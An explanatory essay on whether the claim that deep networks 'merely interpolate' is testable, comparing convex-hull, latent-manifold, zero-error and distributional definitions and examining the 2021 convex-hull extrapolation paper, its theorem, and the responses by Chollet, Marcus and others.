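# Is "deep networks merely interpolate" a testable claim?

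## What did people mean when they said that deep networks merely interpolate?

"Deep networks merely interpolate" is a common criticism of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence behind modern image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Critics hold that a neural network answers well when a question falls among its training examples, and badly or arbitrarily when the question falls beyond them. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) traces results of this kind back to two 1992 papers, by Barnard and Wessels and by Haley and Soloway, and to work that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in 1998. The criticism turned into an open dispute in 2021, when *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) claimed that networks working on data such as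 images almost never interpolate at all. Much of the disagreement turned out to be about what "interpolate" means.

### Networks, training and generalisation

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. It takes a list of numbers and returns another list. In handwritten digit recognition, the field's standard small example, the input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, given as 784 brightness values from 0 to 255. The output is ten scores, one for each digit. The network computes the scores in stages called layers, each working on the results of the one before. A network with many layers is called "deep".

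A deep network learns to recognise a handwritten 7 from examples, not from hand-written rules. Engineers start with random weights and run the network on a training set, a collection of examples with the right answers attached, such as the 60,000 handwritten digits that MNIST provides for training. Gradient descent then repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The goal is generalisation, meaning correct answers on inputs not used in training. To measure it, engineers hold some examples back as a test set and count how many the finished network gets right.

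The test set is necessary because a network can do well on its training set without doing well on new data. François Chollet demonstrates this in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (third edition, 2025) by training a small network on MNIST images whose labels he has shuffled. The error on the training images still goes down, but the error on held-out images does not improve, because the shuffled labels have no relation to the images. A network that can memorise shuffled labels could in principle memorise the genuine ones too, and then it would be useless for new digits. In practice, networks trained on the genuine labels classify new digits very well, and "interpolation" is one proposed explanation of why.

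### Why predicting between known points seems safer

The word "interpolate" comes from the study of curves and time series. According to Balestriero and colleagues, Kolmogorov in 1941 and Wiener in 1949 used "extrapolation" for predicting the future of a fluctuating quantity from its past, and "interpolation" for estimating a value between two observations.

Suppose a thermometer is read at 9:00 and 11:00, in a place where the temperature never changes by more than 2 degrees an hour. The temperature at 10:00 must be within 2 degrees of both readings, but the temperature at midnight, thirteen hours after the last reading, could be 26 degrees away from it. If the readings were instead taken at 9:00 and 21:00, 15:00 would still lie between them, but it would be six hours from either, so the temperature then could differ from both by as much as 12 degrees. Being between two readings keeps the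 error small only when the readings are close together. Some later arguments about networks depend on whether a person takes "interpolate" to mean predicting between data points or near them.

The idea carries over easily to networks when there are only two training inputs. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) considers a straight line through two known inputs and uses a number *s* to mark the position along it. Predictions between the inputs, where *s* is from 0 to 1, are interpolation, and predictions elsewhere on the line are extrapolation. A real training set has thousands or millions of points in hundreds of dimensions or more, so "between" needs a new definition, and at least four are in use.

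### Four senses of one word

In the convex-hull sense, a new input is interpolation if it lies inside or on the boundary of the convex hull of the training inputs. The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains them all. Put as a formula, the new input *x* must be a weighted average of the training inputs,

*x* = λ₁*x*₁ + … + λ_N *x*_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and all the λs adding up to 1.

In a blog post that reproduces the paper *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* and shares its title, machine learning researcher Laura Ruis gives a small example. Four training points form a square: (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The point (1.5, 1.5) is their average with a weight of one quarter each, so it counts as interpolation. The point (2.5, 2) does not, because the training points' first coordinates are all 2 or less, and no weighted average of them can equal 2.5.

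Requiring a new point to lie in the convex hull of the training data is stricter than requiring each of its coordinates to fall within the range seen in training. Given training points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the point (0.9, 0.9) is within the range on both coordinates but well outside the triangle they form. In one dimension the two tests agree, which may be why people switch between them without noticing. The convex hull test depends only on the training data and the new point, so its result is the same however well or badly a network performs.

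In the latent-space sense, a new input is interpolation if it lies between training examples on a low-dimensional surface that the network has learned to approximate. *Deep Learning with Python* explains the reasoning with images of handwritten digits. There are 256 to the power of 784 ways to fill a 28 by 28 pixel grid, and almost none of them look like handwriting. Those that do are not scattered at random, because a slightly altered 7 is still a 7, and one can morph any digit into another through a series of digit-like shapes. Chollet therefore pictures the digits as a smooth surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of possible images.

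If the training set contains an upright 1 and a 1 that leans at 30 degrees, a 1 that leans at 15 degrees lies between them on this surface. The pixel-by-pixel average of the two images is instead a pair of faint crossing strokes that nobody would write. A quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) shows the same difference in numbers. The midpoint of the arc is about (0.71, 0.71), whose coordinates add up to about 1.41, while the coordinates of every weighted average of the two ends add up to exactly 1. The midpoint is therefore interpolation in the latent-space sense but extrapolation in the convex-hull sense. Nobody observes the surface directly, so someone has to estimate it before they can apply the latent-space definition.

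In the zero-error sense, which comes from a separate tradition in statistics, a model interpolates when it fits its training data exactly, like a curve drawn through every given point. The oldest example is the nearest-neighbour method, which stores the whole training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example. It makes no errors on its training data, and it returns an answer for any input, however far from that data. In his notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), the statistician Cosma Shalizi discusses the puzzle that such models raise. He cites Cover and Hart's proof that, with enough data and under some smoothness assumptions, the error rate of nearest neighbours is at most twice that of the best possible rule.

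Shalizi also shows why an exact fit alone is little evidence of how good a model is. If the training labels contain random noise of variance σ², a model that reproduces every label has fitted that noise too. Its expected squared error on fresh labels for the same inputs is 2σ², half from the memorised noise and half from the new noise. This error is the same for every model with an exact fit, so good and bad ones differ only at inputs outside the training set. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, warned that this sense of "interpolate" differs from the one in dispute, and Balestriero and colleagues give the same warning on their first page. The two are still easy to confuse because "interpolation regime" is a standard phrase for a model with zero training error.

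In the distributional sense, a new input is interpolation if it is of a kind that the training distribution makes likely. The distribution gives the probability that some process, such as a camera on a particular road, produces each possible input. For a network trained on daytime photographs of road signs, another daytime photograph is interpolation, and a sign under snow at night is extrapolation. Some writers use a cruder version, in which any input in the distribution's support, the set of inputs with non-zero probability, counts as interpolation.

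An ordinary 7 from the MNIST test set almost certainly lies outside the convex hull of the training images. If Chollet is right about the surface of digits, the 7 lies between training examples on that surface. It is also typical of the training distribution, because the test images came from the same collection. Someone who says that the network extrapolated to this 7 and someone who says that it interpolated can therefore both be right if they use different definitions.

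### The dispute of 2021 and 2022

On 29 June 2021 the psychologist Steven Pinker recommended an article on the universal approximation theorem, the result that a large enough network can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that in high dimension "everything is extrapolation". Felix Hill, a researcher at DeepMind, asked why the criticism that networks only interpolate was so popular if it was "essentially vacuous".

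LeCun's and Hill's objections differ slightly. If LeCun was using the convex-hull sense, as he and his co-authors explicitly did that October, then the criticism is that networks succeed only inside the hull, which is false because they routinely succeed outside it. A vacuous claim cannot be false in this way, because it rules nothing out. Hill's complaint fits a critic who has no independent way of telling where an input lies, and calls it interpolation when the network succeeds and extrapolation when it fails. Or Hill may have meant only that a distinction is useless if it puts every input on the same side. Either way, it was a fair question to put to the critics.

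Marcus answered on 4 July that LeCun had the wrong definition. He has also cast his own version as a conjecture about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. His clearest short account of what he means by "interpolate" and "extrapolate" is in *Not on the Best Path*, a later interview with Leah Hoffmann for *Communications of the ACM*. In 1998 he had trained small networks to copy even numbers and found that they failed on odd ones. He concluded that networks are good at interpolating functions and "not very good at extrapolating" them. He describes the failure as an early case of what people now call distribution shift, which is the distributional sense. In the same interview he also describes the limit in terms of distance, saying that the systems work when an input is in the training set or close to it and break down far enough away. The two accounts do not always agree. For a network that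 saw only even numbers, 7 is a new kind of input even though it is only 1 away from 6 and 8.

Marcus's strongest claim is that a network approximates a function rather than learning it. He compares this with the philosophers' distinction between a concept's meaning and the list of things that fall under it, and says a network has something like the list. Someone who has grasped "copy the input" can apply it to any number, but someone with only a good summary of many worked cases cannot be relied on for a new kind of case.

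On 18 October, Balestriero and colleagues published a paper disputing the beliefs that the best algorithms work so well because they interpolate their training data correctly, and that interpolation happens throughout tasks and datasets. Using the convex-hull definition, they show that the number of training examples needed to keep new inputs inside the hull grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. They write that on any dataset of more than 100 dimensions "interpolation almost surely never happens", and they report the same for the representations that networks compute internally. They conclude that models in use are extrapolating and that, since some of these models outperform people, extrapolation is not something to avoid or a sign of poor generalisation.

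This is a strong argument against explaining the success of networks by saying that new inputs fall inside the hull. Whether it counts against Marcus is less clear. The test images in the paper's experiments came from the same collections as the training images, and the artificial test points came from the same distributions as the artificial training points. All of them are therefore interpolation in the distributional sense, and the experiments contain no example of what Marcus calls extrapolation. The paper's conclusion is also milder than its title. It ends with the hope that these observations will lead to better geometrical definitions of interpolation and extrapolation, ones that do line up with generalisation. Much of this caution was lost when the paper reached a wider public. Two days later, a trade-press report, Synced's *Yann LeCun Team Challenges Current Beliefs on Interpolation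 and Extrapolation* (2021), explained interpolation as estimation within the range of known data, gave the convex-hull definition as the formal version of the same idea, and called the evidence solid.

Chollet replied on 19 October with a thread on latent manifolds, and he gives a chapter-length version of his position in *Deep Learning with Python*. He agrees that mixing images pixel by pixel is hopeless. He argues that the network instead interpolates on a learned approximation of the surface where the data lie, which it can do because natural data have that structure. On this account, the ability to generalise is "more a consequence of the natural structure of your data" than of the model. The training examples must therefore cover the surface densely, especially near the boundaries between categories, and the new input must be very close to something already seen. Chollet calls the result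 local generalisation. He says people also achieve extreme generalisation through abstraction, logic and common sense, and he thinks interpolation cannot supply it.

So Chollet's claim both explains success and predicts failure, and the evidence for the two parts differs. The explanation rests on the manifold hypothesis, that all natural data lie on such low-dimensional surfaces. He calls it accurate "as far as we know" and illustrates it with digits that morph into one another. He extends it to natural language, where it is much harder to picture because there is no obvious continuous path of sentences from one sentence to another. The prediction, that a network should do badly on anything that is not close to its training data, is easier to grasp. But testing it requires a measure of closeness, and the chapter doesn't give one.

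Ruis published her post in November 2021. She had not understood the paper on first reading, so she rebuilt its artificial-data experiments to find out what it claimed. Her curves matched the published ones, although for the slower tests she ran 100 or 1,000 trials instead of the original 500,000. She did not rerun the experiments on real images, which she thinks provide most of the support for the conclusion. To explain the disagreement, she cites David Hume, who suspected that when a controversy goes on for a long time "the disputants affix different ideas to the terms employed". She credits Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun with defining vague terms so precisely that their result is no longer surprising. She leaves open which definition people should use when they talk about generalisation.

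In January 2022 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk devoted an episode to the question and interviewed LeCun and Balestriero. According to the episode notes, LeCun considers it "specious" to call networks interpolators, because everything in high dimensions is extrapolation. He had made the same argument in June, before the paper was there to support it. The hosts wrote that the discussion had completely changed how they thought about neural networks.

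Bonnasse-Gahot gave the most direct technical answer on 18 July 2022. He accepts the geometry of high dimensions but denies that it settles the question. He applies the convex-hull test to a low-dimensional description of a network's internal activity and finds most test images inside the hull. He also argues that the hull is the wrong test, because a new input can be just outside it and cause no trouble, or inside it and far from every training example. He considers nearness to training examples a better guide to whether the network will be right. The thermometer example illustrates the same point, and Chollet's local generalisation is a similar idea. For the simple image classifiers he studied, he concludes that better networks do not extrapolate better but represent the data in a way that makes interpolation easier.

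### The claim in 2025 and 2026

Chollet has not changed his wording. The chapter summary in the third edition, which Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning* reproduces, says that networks can make sense only of inputs "very close to what they've seen during training". A reader's notes on the same chapter from late 2021, Arundel Notes' *Chollet*, contain the identical sentence. He has also applied the idea to chatbots. In a post that ruk.ca reproduces, he describes large language models as a big curve fitted to a very large dataset, which works by "memorization and interpolation" and is very useful for known tasks that match "its training data distribution". That last phrase uses the distributional sense, so Chollet too moves between definitions. But he does not think the description covers every recent system. When OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on his ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024, he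 wrote that it showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison 2024).

Marcus gave his interview to Hoffmann around the same time or a little later, after a paper by six Apple researchers that October. He thinks the paper shows "basically" what he found in 1998, and that today's many-layered networks still have the fault he found in networks with a single hidden layer.

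In recent public remarks, LeCun describes what training achieves in other terms. In a conversation with James Manyika in *Daedalus* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he discusses self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own data. The hope, he says, is that prediction leads the system to "understand the underlying structure" of what it was trained on. He adds that this has proved much harder for video than for text. Marcus would say that networks fail to find the underlying structure, so the two still disagree, though no longer about convex hulls.

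The slogan still appears in print. An appendix to *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (June 2026) has the heading "Strong interpolation, nonexistent extrapolation". Its argument starts from the universal approximation theorem, as the June 2021 exchange did, and ends with the claim that a network "knows nothing outside the support of the data". This is the crudest form of the distributional sense. LeCun's geometric argument does not bear on it, because a new input can lie outside the convex hull of the training examples and still be well inside the support.

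## Does high-dimensional geometry show that every network extrapolates?

For image data, the answer is very nearly yes if extrapolation means predicting outside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues support this with a theorem and with tests on artificial data and standard image datasets. The theorem is wrong as stated, but the correct version helps their case. They aim to refute the adage that algorithms perform worse when they extrapolate than when they interpolate. If ordinary test images already lie outside the hull and networks classify them well, the adage is false in this sense.

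### Why extra coordinates push points out of the hull

An input in the convex hull is a weighted average of the training inputs. This average holds in each coordinate separately, so the input stays in the hull, with the same weights, if we drop the same coordinates from every input. An input outside the hull on some of its coordinates is therefore also outside the hull on all of them together.

The same reasoning covers any linear operation on the inputs, such as averaging neighbouring pixels to make a smaller picture. Adding coordinates can never bring a point back into the hull, but it can move one out. For example, each coordinate of (0.9, 0.9) is within the range covered by the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the point is outside the triangle.

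An equivalent test is to look for weights that make the weighted sum of a point's coordinates larger than the same sum for every training input. Such weights exist exactly when the point is outside the hull. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, does this by looking for a flat boundary with the new image on one side and the whole training set on the other. A 28 by 28 image has 784 coordinates, so there are a great many weighted sums that could be larger for a new image than for every training image.

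### Experiments with artificial data

Balestriero and colleagues first drew *N* training points from a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional bell curve, then drew one more point and checked whether it fell in the hull of the others. They estimated the probability from 500,000 trials. With two coordinates, about 10 training points give a new point an even chance of falling inside. With seven coordinates it takes about 250, by Ruis's reading of the same curves. The number of points needed roughly doubles with each added coordinate.

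Images are not Gaussian noise, and they may lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The paper therefore replaced the Gaussian with a curve that runs around a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. A single number fixes a position along this curve, so its intrinsic dimension is 1 however many coordinates each point has. The number of training points needed still grew exponentially with the number of coordinates. Ruis got a similar result with a smooth curve through randomly chosen points.

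A low intrinsic dimension does not ensure that new points fall inside the convex hull of the training data. Krueger and colleagues (2020) use the example of a circle in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. The convex hull of training points on a circle is a polygon that touches the circle only at those points, so every other point on the circle is outside it, even with a million training points.

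In their third experiment, Balestriero and colleagues placed a four-dimensional Gaussian cloud in higher-dimensional spaces. This time the number of training points needed did not change as the space gained dimensions. The number therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains all the data, rather than on the ambient or intrinsic dimension. Ruis calls this the convex hull dimension. It is 1 for a straight line, 2 for a circle and 3 for a helix, although one number is enough to locate a point on any of them.

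This finding is narrower than the abstract's claim about every dataset with more than 100 dimensions. If inputs with 1,000 coordinates all lay on one plane, new inputs would easily fall inside the convex hull of the training data. We would have to measure whether real data are like that.

### Digits, photographs and network activity

"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" measures what share of each test set lies in the convex hull of the training set for MNIST, CIFAR (small colour photographs, 3,072 numbers each) and ImageNet (larger photographs, 150,528 numbers each). It tests central patches of increasing size and, separately, whole images smoothed and shrunk to the same sizes. Patches can show that a full image is outside the hull, because an image whose patch lies outside the hull of the training patches also lies outside the hull of the full training images. In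 both versions, the share inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of coordinates grew. The largest size tested was 147 coordinates, which is 19% of an MNIST image, 5% of a CIFAR image and less than 1% of an ImageNet image. The paper reports that the share becomes negligible well before the number of coordinates reaches that of a full image.

The share fell at different speeds for the three datasets. The paper explains this with principal component analysis, which finds the flat subspace that captures most of the variation in a dataset. Patches of a given size fitted into fewer dimensions for CIFAR than for MNIST, and into fewer still for ImageNet. This is probably because a small patch from the middle of a large photograph is often close to a single colour.

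Interpolation might still happen in the network's internal description of an image, even if it doesn't happen in the pixels. "Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" tests this with ResNet18, a standard image network that turns each image into 512 numbers before classifying it. The paper reports the share of test images that fall in the hull when 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers are chosen at random. It compares a network with random weights, one trained on ImageNet, and a random linear map to 512 numbers.

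| Test set | Coordinates drawn | Random linear map | Untrained ResNet18 | Trained ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 83% | 94% | 95% |
| MNIST | 20 | 12% | 21% | 52% |
| MNIST | 30 | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 10 | 89% | 88% | 92% |
| CIFAR | 20 | 41% | 23% | 21% |
| CIFAR | 30 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 20 | 48% | 30% | 26% |
| ImageNet | 30 | 22% | 3% | 1% |

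The high shares of images inside the hull on 10 coordinates are not evidence of interpolation on all 512, because adding coordinates can only move images out. The low shares on 30 coordinates do carry over, because the share inside on all 512 cannot be higher. Yousefzadeh used all the coordinates and also found images outside the hull. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, every test image was outside, even in the final summary of 64 numbers.

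The table also shows that the hull has little to do with learning. Training on ImageNet makes ResNet18 useful for classifying ImageNet photographs, but it barely changes the share of those photographs inside the hull, which is 91%, 30% and 3% before training and 90%, 26% and 1% after. Only the MNIST figures differ much, and they are uncertain, with margins of 17 points on the 52% and 12 points on the 14%.

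A point outside the convex hull on the 512 numbers stays outside under any invertible linear map. A linear map that discards information can move it inside, as keeping only 10 of the numbers does for most test images. A nonlinear map can also move it inside, so the geometry doesn't rule out Chollet's reply about a learned surface.

Balestriero and colleagues also warn against trusting two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional data. They took the 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and plotted them in two dimensions using eight popular methods. None of the plots kept every corner outside the hull of the rest, and the distortion mostly made points look like interpolation. A plot in which new inputs sit among the training inputs is therefore weak evidence about where they lie in the original space.

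### The theorem and its correction

Balestriero and colleagues explain the exponential growth with a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a *d*-dimensional ball. In their version, as *d* grows, the probability that a new point falls in the hull of *N* training points tends to 1 if *N* is greater than 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and to 0 if *N* is smaller. They credit the theorem to Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi.

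Bárány and Füredi (1988) answered a different question in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*. They studied the probability that all *n* random points are vertices of their hull, so that none lies inside the hull of the others. They proved that, for every fixed ε > 0, this probability tends to 1 when *n* is 2^(*d*/2) × *d*^(−ε), and to 0 when *n* is 2^(*d*/2) × *d*^(3/4+ε).

The chance that at least one of a set of random points lies inside the convex hull of the others is larger than the chance that a particular point does. For four random points in a square, the chance that all four are vertices of their hull is 25/36, or about 69%, by an exact formula of Valtr's that Balestriero and colleagues also quote. In the other 31% of cases, one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three. It is equally likely to be any of the four, so the chance that a new fourth point lands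 in the triangle of the first three is a quarter of 31%, or less than 8%. With *n* points, the two chances can differ by as much as a factor of *n*. Once *n* is well past 2^(*d*/2), at least one point probably lies inside the hull of the others, but this may still be extremely unlikely for any particular point.

The theorem is right that a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the first *N* points when *N* is below 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, because all *N* + 1 points are then almost certainly vertices of their hull. It is wrong that the new point falls inside when *N* is above that number. Ruis quotes the theorem for Gaussian points, and in seven dimensions the formula gives fewer than two training points, where her curve needs about 250. A limit for large *d* need not be accurate at *d* = 7, but the formula is far too low for large *d* as well.

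For uniformly random points, the chance that a new point falls in the hull equals the expected share of the volume that the hull fills. Pivovarov showed in 2007 that the number of points needed for the hull to fill much of a ball is roughly *d*^(*d*/2), as Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz (2020) report in *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes*. This grows faster than any exponential. At *d* = 100, it gives 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰ points, while the formula in the 2021 paper gives 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³.

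The number is so large because almost all of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, half of the volume is more than 99.3% of the way from the centre to the edge. A slice through a new point at that distance, at right angles to the line from the centre, cuts off a thin cap of the ball. If no training point lies in the cap, the new point is outside the hull. A bound in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) puts the cap's share of the volume at about one part in 10⁹⁵, so there is practically no chance that any of 10¹³ training points is in it. The figure of 10¹⁰⁰ is approximate because the theorem fixes only the rate of growth, but correcting for this would not bring it near 10¹³.

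Other distributions have less extreme thresholds. Bonnet and colleagues give e^(*d*/2) for Gaussian points, and *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* (Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid, 1992) gives about 2.136^*d* for points from a solid cube.

| Distribution of the points | Training points needed | At *d* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, as stated in the 2021 paper | 2^(*d*/2)/*d* | about 10¹³ |
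| Gaussian | e^(*d*/2) | about 5 × 10²¹ |
| Solid cube | 2.136^*d* | about 10³³ |
| Ball, corrected | *d*^(*d*/2) | about 10¹⁰⁰ |

Groemer proved that the ball is the hardest case among convex shapes. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020) use this theorem in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* and also prove that a broad family of distributions needs at least exponentially many points.

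The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that no realistic dataset is large enough for new inputs to fall in the hull. People can imagine collecting ten trillion examples one day. The corrected figure for the ball is greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰, and the figures for the Gaussian and the cube are also far above ten trillion.

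Even so, the "always" in the paper's title requires training inputs and new inputs to come from the same source, as they do with ordinary test sets. Bonnet and colleagues prove that if the training points are scattered much more widely than the new ones, about 3*d* log *d* training points are enough for the hull to contain nearly all new points in the limit, or roughly 1,400 at *d* = 100. Photographs and digits are also not uniform in a ball or a cube, so for real data the argument depends more on the image experiments than on any theorem.

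### A different hull gives the opposite answer

Extrapolation can be defined using boundaries other than the convex hull. In *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, Dubois, Dagan and colleagues (2019) count an input as extrapolation only if at least one of its features falls outside its range in training. Their region of interpolation is a box, which they call the rectangular hull. They note that researchers who define extrapolation explicitly have used rectangular, concave and convex hulls.

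The chance that a new input falls in the box is easy to work out. Take a single coordinate. The new value and the *N* training values are *N* + 1 draws from one distribution, so the new value is the largest with probability 1/(*N* + 1) and the smallest with the same probability. That leaves a probability of (*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1) that it is within the training range. If the *d* coordinates are independent, the probability that all of them are within range is

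((*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1))^*d*.

For 50,000 training inputs of 784 coordinates, the size of the MNIST experiment, this probability is about 97%. Pixels are not independent, but whatever the dependence between them, the chance that at least one is out of range is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2*d*/(*N* + 1), which is 3.1%. At least 96.8% of new digits from the same source should therefore fall in the box.

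The convex hull of 50,000 such points contains almost none of the new ones. If the coordinates are independent and uniform, the points come from a solid cube, and Dyer and colleagues' threshold for 784 dimensions is about 10²⁵⁸ points. So with the same training set, 97% of the new inputs count as interpolation under one definition and practically none under the other. Both definitions are precise, but "outside the training data" is ambiguous unless the speaker names a hull.

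Claims about the box are easier to test than claims about the convex hull. Dubois and colleagues assume that a network will break when an input, or one of the network's own intermediate results, leaves the box, because infinitely many functions agree everywhere inside it and differ outside, so the network is unlikely to have picked the right one. A researcher can test this by comparing the network's results on inputs where everything stays inside the box with its results on inputs where something leaves it. With the convex hull, nearly every ordinary test image is on the same side, so there is hardly anything to compare.

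### What follows about networks

The hull test on pixels ignores the network and the training labels, so it gives the same result for every model trained on the same images. By this test, a network trained on correct labels and one trained on shuffled labels both extrapolate on all new digits, although only the first can classify them correctly. The nearest-neighbour method also extrapolates, even though it only copies the label of a stored image, which most people would call the opposite of going beyond the data.

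Yousefzadeh shows with a toy example that the test misses differences between networks. He trained small networks of 30 neurons on two groups of points in a plane, using three training regimes. All three networks separated the training points perfectly, but they had somewhat different boundaries, both inside and outside the hull. The predicted label of a new point near one of those boundaries can therefore depend on the network, even though the point's position relative to the hull is fixed.

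Balestriero and colleagues agree that hull membership is a poor guide. They conclude that a model's behaviour inside the hull "barely impacts" its generalisation performance, because new samples are almost surely outside. But this is not evidence that networks have a special ability to go beyond their data, since the same geometry applies to nearest-neighbour methods. Nor does it imply that a network will do well on other inputs outside the hull, such as random pixels or photographs of things absent from the training set.

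Krueger and colleagues had made much the same geometric point in an appendix a year earlier. Using the convex-hull definition, they wrote that generalisation "requires" extrapolation when data has high intrinsic dimension, even if test inputs come from the training distribution. They cited Hastie and colleagues (2009) and explained that volume concentrates near the boundary. They were somewhat surprised to find no definition of interpolation or extrapolation in the machine learning literature, and noted that some writers use "extrapolation" for any kind of strong generalisation. The 2021 paper added measurements on standard image datasets. It also corrected the earlier condition by using a curve of intrinsic dimension 1 to show that extrapolation does not require high intrinsic dimension.

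An image's distance from the hull is more informative than whether it lies outside. Yousefzadeh measured this distance for CIFAR-10 by computing the closest point of the hull to each test image. Every test image was outside. The farthest was about 3,500 from the hull, which he puts at about 27% of the hull's diameter of 13,621. But the diameter is a large distance to compare against, since it is nearly the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one, about 14,100. Two training images are on average 4,838 apart, and the farthest test image is almost three quarters of that distance from the hull.

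Yousefzadeh says that classifying these images takes extrapolation "to some moderate degree". When he shuffled the pixels of all the training and test images, the shuffled test images were much farther from the shuffled hull. Real test images are fairly close to the hull, meaning that some mixture of training images comes near each one. In one of his examples, the closest point of the hull was a mixture of 26 training images. But the difference between a test image and its closest point is not just noise, since moving an image to the hull visibly changed features of the object in it.

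Distances of this kind can also be used to classify images. Yousefzadeh reports that he and Furong Huang described each MNIST digit with 100 numbers and measured how far each test digit was from the hull of each class of training digits. These distances were enough to predict the right label for more than 98.5% of the test digits. A digit can therefore lie outside the hull of the training set and still be easy to label from its distances to the class hulls.

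He therefore separates moderate extrapolation, which stays within the training set's scope, from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as using a shoe classifier to find tumours in liver scans. He uses the word "extrapolation" only for the moderate kind. He does not claim to know where the boundary is, and pixel distance is not a reliable way to find it. Changing the background of a cat photo, or moving the cat to another corner, can shift the image a long way in pixel space even though it still shows a cat.

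## Can the claim be saved by looking inside the network?

Chollet's reply to the hull argument is that pixel space may be the wrong place to measure interpolation, because moving a cat to another corner of a photograph can shift the image a long way in pixel space. If training fits a curve to the surface on which images lie, networks do interpolate, in the latent-space sense, wherever the training data are dense. To test this, someone has to find that surface and show that a network's errors depend on it.

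### How a fitted curve could generalise

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) illustrates such a surface with mobile phones, whose positions in three-dimensional space lie on the Earth's curved two-dimensional surface. The midpoint of a straight line from a phone in London to one in New York is about 600 km underground, but the midpoint of the shortest route over the surface is in the Atlantic, where a phone could be on a ship.

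In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet compares the data to a sheet of paper crumpled into a ball. Two spots that are far apart on the sheet can touch in the ball. Each layer of a network makes one simple movement, and together the layers uncrumple the sheet. He makes the same comparison in *The limitations of deep learning*, on the Keras Blog.

A network with enough weights can fit any training data, even with shuffled labels, so Chollet has to explain why training on genuine data gives a useful curve. He argues that gradient descent changes the curve gradually. The curve starts as a random shape, and if training goes on long enough, the network memorises the training points. Somewhere in between, the curve roughly follows the surface on which the data lie, and the network can then handle new inputs between its training examples.

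Chollet calls the curve smooth. For the most common type of network it is in fact made of flat pieces with kinks where they meet, as Freeborn (2026), a philosopher, explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. The kinks do little harm to the argument, which depends on how fast the output can change. Suppose the right answer changes by at most *A* per unit of distance and the network's output by at most *B*. If the network is right at a training input that is a distance *r* away, its error at the new input is at most

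(*A* + *B*) × *r*.

In the thermometer example, *A* is 2 degrees an hour. If *B* is also 2, an estimate for one hour after a reading is off by at most 4 degrees. This limit depends only on the distance to the training example, not on whether the new input is between two examples. For a classifier, the right answer jumps at the boundary between two categories, so no value of *A* covers the jump. This is one reason to want especially dense training data near such boundaries, as Chollet does.

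Dense coverage is feasible only if the surface has few dimensions. An even grid of 60,000 images, the size of the MNIST training set, has about 16 images along each side in four dimensions, 4 in eight dimensions and 2 in sixteen. In all 784 pixel dimensions, even 2 per side would take 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶.

One of Chollet's own experiments suggests that the coverage need not be as complete as he says. He compared adding 784 columns of random noise to each MNIST image with adding 784 columns of zeros, neither of which adds information about the digit. The network with the noise columns was about one percentage point less accurate on held-out images, which Chollet attributes to accidental correlations between noise and labels. But the noise also gives the data 784 new directions in which to vary, which no training set could cover densely. If a network needed dense coverage of the whole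 surface, its accuracy should have collapsed. It apparently needs coverage only in the directions that matter for the answer, and finding those requires looking at what the network computes.

### Where the surface runs out

Chollet limits his claim to problems where such a surface exists. He says a network can generalise only "if your data forms a manifold where points can be interpolated". Recognising prime numbers is the usual example of a problem without one. 13 is prime but its neighbours 12 and 14 are not, so the answers for nearby numbers are little help. *Revisiting the Manifold Hypothesis*, a forum post, reports that networks of a kind that solves difficult vision problems correctly identified at most 0.1% of primes. The researcher ran this test as a sanity check and expected the networks to fail.

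However, the limit depends on how the numbers are written. If each number from 11 to 120 is described by its remainders after division by 2, 3, 5 and 7, the primes are exactly the numbers with no zero remainder, which is an easy pattern for a network to learn. Larger numbers require more divisors, since 121 is 11 × 11 but has no zero remainder for these four. So "there is no surface" is a claim about both a problem and a way of describing it.

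Another objection concerns Chollet's claim that smooth paths connect all the samples. This is easy to believe for digits but harder to believe for natural images in general, where it is unclear what series of natural images would lead from a page of print to a coral reef. One could film a journey from one to the other, but the frames along the way would show unrelated things, such as airports, and would give no useful information about either end. If the objection is right, natural images lie on many separate surfaces, and "between" has no meaning for two images on different ones. Chollet's statement that one can always interpolate between two inputs would then be false, but his account of local generalisation would still hold, because it needs only some nearby training examples on the same surface.

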